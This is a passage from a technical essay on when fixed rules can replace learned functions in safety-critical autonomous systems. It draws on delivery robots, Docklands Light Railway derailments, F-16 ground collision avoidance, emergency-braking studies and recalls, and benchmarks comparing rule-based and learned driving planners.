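- Is the difficulty in perceiving or in deciding?

The team has to identify which state affects safety before it can answer the question about measurement. Osborne and Hawkins use rain as an example. Rain can affect safety by reducing surface friction or obscuring a sensor. Existing technology can reliably monitor both effects, but forecasting rain at an exact location is much harder. A system that measured friction could use a written threshold, and would also respond when a spilled drink made the surface slippery.

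Osborne and Hawkins similarly separate detecting an object from classifying it. Early in a design, the team may know only that the robot must detect objects to keep a safe distance. Later analysis determines whether it must also identify them. Measuring the distance to an object can be simple, while telling a person from a coat stand usually takes a trained classifier. If the robot can safely keep the same distance from both, it doesn't need the classifier.

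Listing the right actions is easy at a blind corner, where slowing down is almost always reasonable. An automatic insulin pump can only increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion, but the right choice may depend on the patient's other illnesses as well as the blood sugar reading. To find out whether the right actions can be listed, designers can ask several experienced people to write the list independently. If they disagree but can explain why, their reasons may supply conditions missing from the list. If they agree on individual cases but cannot state the rule they are using, that is some evidence for using a learned function.

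Restricting a system's surroundings is often the easiest way to reduce the decisions it has to make. Lesage's *Practical guidance* describes factories that use cages to separate robots from operators, which reduces the range of possible interactions. A caged robot doesn't have to decide how to pass a person. The York robots were not allowed on stairs, so they didn't have to decide how to descend them, although Osborne and Hawkins treat that ban as a customer's restriction that might only incidentally improve safety. Preparation can also remove decisions. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot that receives a detailed map of inspection points in advance, so it doesn't have to work out where to look.

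This fits the hierarchy of control, a ranking used in workplace safety that puts removing a hazard above guarding against it. The regulatory and assurance bodies at Abeywickrama and colleagues' workshop expected evidence that developers had applied this ranking to autonomous equipment. Changing the surroundings can also cause problems. A collaborative robot is meant to work on the same part as a person, and a cage prevents this. A separate corridor for robots may send people along a longer or more crowded route.

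McDermid and colleagues recommend two separate safety analyses, one for errors in the system's model of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision, and one for decisions that would be undesirable even if the model were perfect. A designer can apply this distinction by imagining perfect sensors and asking whether someone could then write down the response. At a temporary blind corner someone could, so the difficulty is perception, and any learned function can be confined to that, with a fixed rule acting on its output. In the imagined warship fire, the difficulty was deciding what to do, because there was no agreed response to write down even though the system already had information about the leak, the engineers and the battle.

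The answers below illustrate how the questions might apply to the delivery robots. A real team would have to check each answer in its own building.

| Decision | Direct measurement | Action listed in advance | Change to the surroundings | Main difficulty | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing at a permanent corner** | Position on the plan | Slow down | Building enforces a limit | Neither | Fixed |
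| **Slowing at a temporary corner** | Perhaps, by comparing the view with the map | Slow down | Keep corridors clear | Perceiving | Fixed comparison with the map |
| **Avoiding stairs** | Position on the plan | Stay away | Put a barrier at the top | Neither | Fixed |
| **Passing a person in a corridor** | Distance, but not the person's intentions | Only partly, because stopping may block the way | Use a separate route or quiet hours | Both | Fixed slowing, then a check on what it misses |

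The answers can change with the operating domain. In a hospital corridor full of trolleys, for example, the map might almost never match the view, so a robot using the fixed comparison would move slowly all day.

### Where SACE begins

The University of York's SACE guidance (version 1.1, July 2026) helps developers build a safety case for an autonomous system in a complex environment, such as a road or a hospital. The first stage begins with a description of the developers' concept for the autonomous system, so a team could complete all eight stages without asking whether the system needed to be autonomous.

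Hawkins and colleagues do mention that autonomy brings new risks, which developers must weigh against its safety benefits. But they treat this as part of defining "sufficiently safe", which has to be settled before SACE is applied. That is a reasonable limit for guidance on assurance, but a buyer should not take a SACE safety case as proof that anyone considered a simpler design.

The first three stages still contain much of what a team needs to ask the question. In Stage 1, developers define what the system will do autonomously, describe its operating domain and list its operating scenarios. Often only part of the machine's work is autonomous. In one example, an office delivery robot relies on a person to load its packages safely. Stage 2 includes a decision analysis much like that of Osborne and colleagues, followed by a check that the team has found all the hazardous scenarios. In Stage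 3, developers write the safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to mitigate those scenarios.

A team can't tell which decisions need autonomy until it has analysed them, but under SACE it analyses them only after choosing an autonomous concept. The go/no-go questions about autonomy that Spayne and colleagues propose would fit before Stage 1. The team asks these questions after mapping the operating environment and broadly assessing the risks, so it already has some analysis to work from.

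A practical solution is to do a rough version of the first two stages before settling on a concept. The team can outline the surroundings, draw the flow chart, fill in a table for the most dangerous decisions and apply the four questions. The concept that goes into Stage 1 would then list the decisions that still seem to need autonomy, along with the fixed responses the team considered for each. SACE is iterative, so the team can revise the list at a later stage. For example, if the team finds in Stage 2 that a supposedly difficult decision arises at only three junctions in a building, changing the junctions may be easier than assuring a learned function.

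### How the search goes wrong

A decision can look simpler than it is when a model of the surroundings omits relevant features. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office model that lists "doors" without their material. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door. A team working from that model might conclude that a distance reading and a rule to stop are enough, and the robot would then drive into the door. Similarly, a model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area that lists only "people" can leave out safety-critical differences between children and adults. Teams also tend to focus on the people and objects involved in the task, and can forget about a visitor who has nothing to do with the delivery.

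Too much detail can make autonomy look necessary when it isn't. Osborne and Hawkins describe an approach in which analysts list every conceivable object with its size, colour and texture, and even each person's clothing. This leads to requirements to detect and classify all of it, which call for more complex sensors and more training data, perhaps with no safety benefit. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with broad categories, such as moving and static objects, and add detail when a safety analysis shows that it matters. This keeps the model manageable, but starting broadly is risky, as the translucent door shows, so the analysis has to be good enough to expose what the first draft left out. They had tried their approach on only one system.

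Perception systems can also contain decisions. Suppose a detector gives each possible obstacle a confidence score between 0 and 1 and reports only those scoring above 0.8. The flow chart shows only the question of whether there is an obstacle ahead, but whoever set the threshold has already decided that the robot will carry on when the score is 0.7. Lowering the threshold would make the robot miss fewer obstacles but stop unnecessarily more often. If a software developer sets the number to improve average accuracy, the safety team may never discuss this safety trade-off. The chart should therefore show such thresholds as decision points.

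A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is even harder to analyse, because it has no clear boundary between perceiving and deciding. The team can list the situations the network faces and the options it has without looking inside it, but can't easily tell whether it took a wrong turn because it missed an obstacle or because it responded badly to one. Choosing this design early makes it difficult to replace individual decisions with fixed responses later.

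Finally, a requirement can be worded so that only autonomy satisfies it. "The robot shall recognise people approaching a corner and predict their paths" more or less specifies a learned function. "The robot shall be able to stop before reaching anyone who comes round a corner" states the safety need, which a speed limit might meet. Hawkins and colleagues advise writing system-level requirements about behaviour visible from outside the machine. Their example requires a car to keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, and leaves the requirements for the car's own braking system until later in the design.

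The York robots' requirements include both styles. The rule to slow to 0.25 metres per second near a blind corner describes behaviour, while the rule that the robot "shall be aware of blind corners on its planned path" describes something inside the machine. Taken alone, the second rule could lead a developer to build a corner detector when a plan with the corners marked and a low speed would be enough. Wording can also favour fixed behaviour. A rule such as "the robot shall stop whenever an object is within one metre" excludes every design that steers around the object, including those less likely to block a corridor.

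## Designing the fixed alternative

A team can fairly compare a speed limit near blind corners with a learned corner detector only if it has worked out the speed limit's sensor and threshold and the robot's stopping distance. Fixed responses take four main forms: the interlock, the state machine, the feedback controller and the triggered emergency manoeuvre. Most machines combine several of them.

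### Interlocks and state machines

An interlock blocks an action while a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven has one that prevents it from running with its door open. The Docklands Light Railway, the driverless line in east London, has several, according to the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010). Devices on the track count the axles that enter and leave each section. While a train occupies a section containing points, the movable rails that direct trains between tracks, the signalling system will not move those points. If a train stops communicating with the central computer, it halts until it receives authorisation to continue, and the system keeps other trains out of its section.

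Interlocks are easy to check because the condition and the blocked action are both simple. But an interlock can only block actions, such as movement, so it can't get a machine out of a dangerous situation.

A state machine is a list of modes, with the events that move the system from one mode to another. The Docklands trains have three driving modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|
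| **Automatic** | The computer, at up to 80 km/h | Full |
| **Protected manual** | A member of staff at the front | Emergency brakes if the train goes too fast or leaves before its route is set |
| **Emergency shunt** | A member of staff, with the control centre's permission | Limited, with a top speed of 20 km/h |

Designers can check a state machine by making a table with modes as rows and events as columns, then filling in the response for every cell. Three modes and five events make 15 cells. An empty cell marks a situation for which nobody has chosen a response.

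### Feedback controllers

A feedback controller keeps a measured quantity close to a target. The most common kind is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It starts from the error e, which is the target minus the measurement, and calculates its output u as follows:

u(t) = P·e(t) + I·∫e(t) dt + D·de(t)/dt

Engineers tune three numbers, P, I and D. The P term responds to the present error, the I term to the error accumulated so far, and the D term to how quickly the error is changing.

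Suppose a robot should travel at 1 m/s and a ramp slows it to 0.8 m/s. With P set to 50, the error of 0.2 makes the motor push with 10 newtons. If holding a steady speed on the ramp takes 10 newtons, the P term alone will leave the robot at 0.8 m/s, because any gain in speed would weaken the push. The I term grows while the error remains, until it supplies the 10 newtons itself and the robot is back at 1 m/s. The D term reduces the push when the error is shrinking fast, which reduces overshoot, but it also amplifies noise from the speed sensor.

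The integral (I) term has a fault called windup. If a jammed door holds the robot still for ten seconds, the term accumulates error the whole time, and the robot lurches forward when somebody frees the door. Engineers usually prevent this by capping the term, which requires them to anticipate the problem.

Model-predictive control uses a model of the machine, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), to predict the next state x from the present state and the action u. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions that minimises a cost over a short period ahead, such as:

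Σ [(x(k) − r(k))² + w·u(k)²]

Here r is the target and w is the weight given to saving effort. The actions must also keep the robot within limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from a wall. The controller carries out only the first action, measures the result and searches again. Because the limits apply to the predicted states, the controller can start braking for a wall well before the robot gets close.

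A controller that computes its actions from a model, an objective function and a set of limits is near the edge of fixed behaviour, because nobody lists the actions individually. It still counts as fixed if people wrote all three and the controller only follows a target that comes from elsewhere. If the model came from training, the controller is a learned function. Sometimes no sequence of actions satisfies every limit, for example when a person steps inside the minimum distance, so designers also have to specify what the machine does then.

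*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* lists three properties to check in a feedback controller:

- **A validated model.** Engineers should check the model against the real world and base it on valid data. If they measured a robot's braking when it was empty, the model may be wrong for a full load.
- **Valid abstractions.** Any simplification in the implementation must be justified. The equations may treat time as continuous, for example, while the software reads its sensors ten times a second. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 centimetres between readings.
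- **Robustness to variation.** The controller must cope when the machine's performance changes or differs from the model, as it will when brakes wear or a floor is wet.

A fixed controller can have faults that engineers won't find by reading its equation. Checking for these faults is still manageable, because a PID controller has only three numbers to tune and engineers can vary each one.

### Triggered emergency manoeuvres

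A triggered emergency manoeuvre is an action that designers prepare in advance and the system carries out only when a calculation predicts harm. In a car, the system may calculate the time to collision by dividing the gap to the obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a stationary van and approaching at 10 m/s would hit it in two seconds.

The main design choice is when to trigger the fixed response. Triggering earlier leaves more margin for a slippery road or a slow sensor, but it also interrupts more drivers who were about to brake or steer around the obstacle themselves.

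### Five conditions for a fixed response

A fixed response can be enough when it meets the following five conditions. They are a synthesis, not a published test, and a team would need to judge each one for its own system.

1. The dangerous state is measurable.
2. A safe action is known and available.
3. The surroundings are bounded, or people can make them so.
4. The response finishes in time.
5. False activations are tolerable.

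The Docklands axle counters meet the measurement condition for trains, because a train on a section of track always has axles, but they can't detect a tool lying on the rail. RAIB's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train, near Deptford Bridge station, London* (2009) describes how a train derailed in April 2008 after hitting a steel drilling jig that workers had left near the station.

For a boiler with rising pressure, the safe action is to cut off the fuel. A car may have no equivalent when a pedestrian steps out too close for it to stop, because swerving might save the pedestrian or hit a cyclist in the next lane. The action must also remain available after the failure that makes it necessary. Cutting the power to a robot arm stops its motors, but the arm may drop what it is holding unless a spring applies the brake when the power goes off.

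A fenced warehouse aisle used only by robots is bounded because its designers can list nearly everything a robot will meet there, which they couldn't do for a shopping street. A team can sometimes create a boundary with a fence, a locked door or restricted hours, but somebody then has to maintain it.

Whether a false activation is tolerable depends on what it does and how often it happens. Some table saws stop the blade within milliseconds when they detect skin. If damp wood triggers the brake, the owner loses a blade and a brake cartridge, which most people would find annoying but acceptable. A lorry that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a serious crash. False activations are also harder to tolerate when real dangers are rare. Suppose a vehicle meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres and brakes wrongly once every 10,000. Ten of every eleven activations will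 then be false, and drivers may try to turn the system off.

### Working out the stopping distance

For a vehicle that stops, the timing condition comes down to a short formula:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The stopping distance d has two parts. The vehicle first covers vt, its speed multiplied by the reaction time, which includes sensing, computing and the delay before the brakes take effect. It then covers v²/(2a) while braking at a deceleration of a. The following figures assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s²:

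| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25 m/s** | 0.125 m | 0.03 m | 0.16 m |
| **0.5 m/s** | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | 0.38 m |
| **1 m/s** | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| **2 m/s** | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |

The York delivery robots are limited to 0.25 m/s. At that speed, a robot approaching a corner where its sensors reach only half a metre ahead would stop with 34 centimetres to spare. At 1 m/s it would need one metre to stop, twice the distance available. The same formula gives the highest speed at which a robot can stop within its sensor range, which is about 0.62 m/s for a range of half a metre.

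A low speed also makes the design less sensitive to errors in estimating the braking. If the deceleration is only 0.5 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 1.0, while one moving at 0.25 m/s needs only 3 extra centimetres.

These distances assume that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.05 metres in the 0.75 seconds that the slower robot takes to stop, so the sensor needs to detect the person from about 1.2 metres away. A robot moving at 1 m/s takes 1.5 seconds to stop, which increases the required detection distance to 3.1 metres. Tests that use only stationary objects, such as cardboard boxes, will not reveal the need for this extra distance.

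Reaction time can add more to a train's stopping distance than braking does. After the Deptford Bridge train hit the jig, it travelled 54 metres in the five seconds before its emergency brakes came on and another 34 metres before it stopped. In those five seconds, a member of staff felt the train jolting and turned a key to stop it.

### The Docklands Light Railway

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR) runs its trains automatically, and its designers separated the safety system from the one that runs the timetable. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and limits their speed. Automatic train operation handles station stops and starts, and RAIB classes it as non-safety. A fault in the timetable software should therefore cause a delay, not a collision. The railway opened in August 1987 with 11 trains and 15 stations. By its thirtieth anniversary it had 45 stations and carried 122 million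 passengers a year, according to Intelligent Transport's *Celebrating 30 years of the DLR*.

The railway meets the five conditions when the hazard is a collision between trains. It can detect where the trains are, stopping is usually safe, and its operating domain is narrow. McDermid and colleagues credit the railway with a good safety record but give no accident rate. The two derailments that RAIB investigated caused no injuries, and both happened where the automatic system depended on people.

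Automatic trains at Deptford Bridge depended on staff to keep the track clear, and on 4 April 2008 that safeguard failed. Engineers worked on the line at night, so each morning, before passenger services began, staff were supposed to run an empty "sweep" train at reduced speed with an employee at the front watching for obstructions. That day the controller told an employee to sweep in both directions. The employee replied that he would return in normal automatic mode, and the controller didn't correct him. The train picked up passengers and hit a jig on the track at about 37 km/h with 59 people on board. The automatic system could not detect that the sweep was unfinished.

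The derailment near West India Quay in March 2009 began with false activations. Faulty axle counting made empty tracks appear occupied eight times in one morning, and each time the affected trains braked automatically. These stops were safe, but the trains then had to be restarted, and one employee drove a train carrying 80 passengers in emergency shunt mode. A set of points ahead was in the wrong position. The procedure required the controller to reserve the points in the correct position, but the controller had not done so, and the lamp that should have warned the employee was out. The train derailed at about 10 km/h.

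The mode meant for the worst conditions had the least automatic protection. Designers of a fixed response that stops a machine should therefore also design the restart, including who authorises it and what that person must check. They should also estimate how often restarts will happen, since a procedure that works once a year may fail when tired staff have to repeat it all morning.

In a later incident at Bank station, a train's doors trapped a passenger's coat and the sensors didn't detect it. RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station* found that defects in the CCTV prevented the employee on board from seeing it. British Trams Online's *RAIB report into door trap incident on DLR released* repeats the investigators' reminder that door sensors can't always detect small objects, so staff must look before the train leaves.

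### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) responds with one manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity.

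According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision with the ground from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map, and starts the avoidance manoeuvre at the last instant. The pilot can override it. By the definitions used here, the system is automation, because people chose the action in advance and the software only calculates when to start it. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, instead describes it as the "leading edge of autonomy".

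That calculation is still demanding. In a simplified case, an aircraft flies at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll level, and then pulls up with a net upward-curving acceleration of about 4g. In a 30-degree dive, it loses 100 metres during the roll and about 140 during the pull-up. In a 60-degree dive, it loses about 170 and 510 metres. A single trigger height would be too low for the steep dive or needlessly high for the shallow one. The manoeuvre can be simple because the trigger accounts for the aircraft's motion.

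The system is designed to trigger late. Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, requires that it activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, so a system that triggered earlier would keep interrupting them. In the first recorded save, according to Air Force Magazine, the system recovered an F-16 from a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before it would have hit the ground.

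Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the pages were updated at different times. Both counts seem to be several years old. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind, but neither page gives the number of flying hours, failed recoveries or false activations needed to check that claim.

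Auto GCAS's task suits a fixed response unusually well because the ground is stationary and already mapped, and pulling up is nearly always right. The case for a fixed response would be weaker near a new radio mast that is missing from the map, or if the aircraft had to avoid another aircraft whose pilot was also trying to avoid it.

### What automatic emergency braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). Nearly all new US cars, vans and pickups up to 10,000 pounds now have it, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

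The largest study of its effects is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. Its researchers linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states, and estimated these reductions:

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes** | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
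| **The same, with moderate or worse injury** | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| **The same, with serious or fatal injury** | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The pedestrian version of the system reduced single-vehicle crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside a vehicle by only 8.5 per cent. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and can step into the road with little warning, which makes measurement and timing harder. That may explain much of the difference, though the study did not test it.

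The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so for both equipped and unequipped cars, they compared how often the cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. If unequipped cars hit others 100 times for every 100 times they were hit, and equipped cars hit others 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49 per cent. The real analysis also adjusted for factors such as weather, the driver's age and the speed limit.

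This method assumes that emergency braking does not affect how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. False activations can cause such crashes, which would make the system look more effective than it is. The distortion is probably small. If emergency braking increased these crashes by 2 per cent, the true reduction would be about 48 per cent instead of 49. PARTS also cites a comparison based on miles travelled that supports the method. The researchers knew only whether a car had the system when it left the factory, so their estimates include cars whose drivers had switched it off, which would make the system look less effective.

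Newer systems work better. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 per cent for 2021–2023. (The study's summary gives 44 and 53 per cent.)

### False activations on the road

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because they could brake earlier than drivers expected. It had received 376 reports, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). Four described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. General Motors recalled 55,755 vehicles for unexpected emergency braking and, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026), had repaired 93 per cent of them by April 2026.

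The consequences may be worse for heavy vehicles. Since May 2023, NHTSA has been investigating false braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. It has collected 347 reported incidents, including 24 crashes or fires and 13 incidents with injuries. These reports are not confirmed failures, but drivers also don't report every unnecessary stop.

For ordinary cars, the benefit of emergency braking seems much larger than the harm. It prevents roughly half of the crashes it targets, while Hyundai's reports amount to about nine for every 10,000 vehicles, and about one in a hundred of those involved a crash. A bad threshold still needs correcting, which Hyundai could do with a software update while keeping the protection.

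The US standard for emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), requires cars to avoid a collision in track tests at up to 100 km/h and includes two tests for false activation. Choosing when to trigger the brakes is much harder at high speeds. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at 8 m/s². At 36 km/h the car needs about 9 metres to stop, so the system can wait until 0.9 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h the car needs about 57 metres, so the system has to trigger the brakes two seconds before impact, when an attentive driver could still change lanes.

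In preliminary government tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, as announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. It also asked for data on false braking.

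### Which parts of emergency braking are learned

In most current cars with a front camera, trained networks detect and classify vehicles and pedestrians in the image. Hand-written code usually estimates the time to collision and compares it with a threshold, and engineers also specify the braking response in advance. The exact division between learned and hand-written parts varies between models, and manufacturers seldom publish it. Older radar-based systems needed less machine learning.

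Emergency braking therefore often uses a fixed decision rule that acts on learned perception. Its record supports that combination, but the 49 per cent figure doesn't prove that fixed behaviour is enough on its own. PARTS did not separate systems with learned perception from those without it, so its results can't show how much the learning contributed.

An automatic braking system can brake wrongly because its threshold is badly set or because it misidentifies an object, and the two faults may need different fixes. Hyundai's recall report attributes the early braking to camera software that engineers had "conservatively tuned" using speed, the driver's input and the distance to other vehicles, and the remedy was to change the tuning. In the Daimler investigation, the suspected problem is that the system identifies an object inaccurately and stops the truck for it. A better threshold may not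 fix that, because even a correct rule will brake if the system detects an obstacle that isn't there.

### How a fixed design goes wrong

Even when an engineer can read a rule in a minute, its faults may take months to diagnose on the road. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025, first reproduced the early braking in June, and decided on a recall in May 2026. Each part of the trigger may have looked reasonable on paper, but in ordinary traffic the system braked a little earlier than drivers expected to. A team should therefore test a fixed response in normal operation as well as in emergencies, and count the unwanted activations.

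Another mistake is to calculate with typical values. A robot that usually brakes at 1 m/s² may brake at half that rate with a full load on a polished floor, so the design should use the worst value the team expects, with a margin. The same applies to reaction times, which may average 0.5 seconds but occasionally reach two seconds when the computer is busy. At 1 m/s, a two-second delay would add 1.5 metres more to the stopping distance than the average would.

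Teams can also spoil a simple rule with exceptions. If a robot keeps stopping for a glass door, somebody may add an exception for that part of the corridor, and the robot will then fail to stop for a person standing there. Moving the sensor or marking the glass would keep the rule intact. A few exceptions may be harmless if the team tests them together. If the list grows after every trial, the surroundings probably aren't bounded enough for a fixed response, and the team has good reason to test a learned function against the fixed one.

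## Direct comparisons of fixed and learned control

Researchers have tested specified and learned controllers on the same task in driving, insulin delivery, aircraft collision avoidance and drone flight, and each type has performed better in some comparisons. Most of the specified controllers are more elaborate than an interlock or a single threshold. They calculate actions from models, goals and limits that people wrote.

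### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It tests planners, the software that chooses a car's path and speed. A planner drives through 15-second scenes and receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying clear of other vehicles. If it causes a collision or leaves the road, its score for that scene usually falls to zero.

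Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The left side is the car's acceleration. On the right, a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how the car eases off as it nears its target speed. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the margin is 20 metres and the car is moving at half its target speed. The car accelerates at about 0.7 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres and brakes at about 3 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres.

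Their planner, PDM-Closed, uses this formula to generate 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It assumes that other road users will keep moving at a constant velocity, simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores the results and follows the best one. If that one would cause a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop.

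Dauner and colleagues tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The surrounding cars respond to the planner in the reactive version and repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive version.

| Planner | How it was made | Reactive | Non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PDM-Closed** | Specified | 92 | 93 |
| **IDM alone** | Specified | 77 | 76 |
| **PlanCNN** | Learned | 72 | 73 |
| **GC-PGP** | Learned | 55 | 59 |
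| **Urban Driver** | Learned | 50 | 53 |
| **Replay of the human driver** | Recorded | 80 | 94 |

The old formula scored higher than every learned planner in the table. The human driver's entry is a recording, which can't respond when the simulated traffic does something new, so its low reactive score is not a sign of bad driving.

The learned planners had mostly been trained to predict where a human driver would go next. During training, each prediction starts from the human's actual position. In simulation, each starts from wherever the planner's earlier errors have taken the car, and small errors can build up until the car leaves the road. Dauner and colleagues found that the planners that predicted human paths best tended to drive worst.

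The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked 25 teams on both driving and prediction. PDM-Closed predicts human paths badly, so Dauner and colleagues added a network that adjusted its planned trajectory only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator uses only those first two seconds to control steering and speed, so the network raised the prediction score on Val14 from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version of this hybrid won the challenge.

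The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, so the result applies to planning but not to perception tasks such as recognising a pedestrian in the rain. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes. It also chose its trajectories with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's own, an advantage it wouldn't have on a real road.

### How learned planners caught up

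Learned planners now lead on the same benchmark. The best of them used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In self-play, the surrounding cars run copies of the same network.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, trained a planner in this way without any human demonstrations. Most of them work for Applied Intuition, which develops vehicle software. They compared it with earlier planners on reactive Val14 and on InterPlan, a harder set of 80 scenes with roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and heavy traffic:

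| Planner | How it was made | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TerraZero** | Reinforcement learning | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| **Gigaflow** | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | Not reported |
| **SPDM, 15 candidates** | Specified | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| **PDM-Closed** | Specified | 92.1 | 42 |
| **SPDM, 60 candidates** | Specified | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| **Diffusion Planner** | Learned from human driving | 82.7 | 25.8 |

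The two-point gap between TerraZero and PDM-Closed on Val14 matters less than their gap on InterPlan. Much of the InterPlan gap comes from the limited set of manoeuvres that PDM-Closed considers. SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, gained more than 21 points on InterPlan when it considered 60 candidates instead of 15. Better forecasts would have helped much less. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), perfect knowledge of where everyone else would go raised PDM-Closed's non-reactive score on InterPlan only from 42.5 to 47.0.

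Wu and colleagues criticise SPDM because no single setting does well on both benchmarks. They used one trained network for both, but adjusted it for each benchmark through inputs that set how much weight it gives to goals such as comfort and speed. Its training included traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers much like those in InterPlan, as well as cars controlled by IDM, which also controls the traffic in both benchmarks.

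That last overlap could make a learned planner look better than it is. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained planners by self-play and counted the collisions the planners caused. The collision rate was near zero when the surrounding cars ran the same network, but roughly ten times higher or more when IDM controlled them. Training for longer didn't close the gap. TerraZero trained with a mixture of drivers, which should reduce the problem, but neither Val14 nor InterPlan would show how well it drives around a kind of driver that was not in its training.

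Distelzweig and colleagues consider the Val14 benchmark too easy because a planner can score well by following the lane and checking for collisions. They selected 1,000 scenes in which cars have to negotiate, such as merges and blocked lanes, and another 1,000 at random. With IDM traffic, their learned planner scored 45 on the negotiation scenes, compared with 24 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed scored 64 and the learned planner 58. A cautious rule-based planner can wait forever for a gap, but its caution does little harm in routine traffic. Their simulator did not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

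Planner rankings can also depend on the choice of simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with more realistic ones and found that the rankings changed, especially in difficult scenes.

### Sixteen textbook planners on learned perception

The nuPlan results don't show whether a specified planner still does well when its information comes from a fallible camera system. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD, a learned model that turns camera images into a planned path. UniAD's intermediate outputs include detected objects, forecasts of their movement and a map of the drivable road. The study left the perception system that produces these outputs unchanged and replaced only the planner with each of sixteen textbook designs.

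The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. In 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. The textbook planner searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's movement along it. In the 80 scenarios where a stationary car blocked the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the textbook planner hit it in 13.

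UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so perception alone can't explain those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car. The cause might have been a missed object, a bad forecast or a situation neither planner could handle. Look did not run the planners with perfect perception to find out.

Choosing the best of sixteen designs after the test makes textbook planning look better than it is. Nine scored above UniAD's planner and seven below, and the average of all sixteen was 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's. But Look had not tuned any of them for HUGSIM, and two similar designs both gained at least nine points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

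Even the best textbook planner brought no improvement when other cars steered at the test car. UniAD did not forecast the turn, and such a planner will not detect a collision if it checks against a wrong forecast.

### Neural networks that copy an insulin controller

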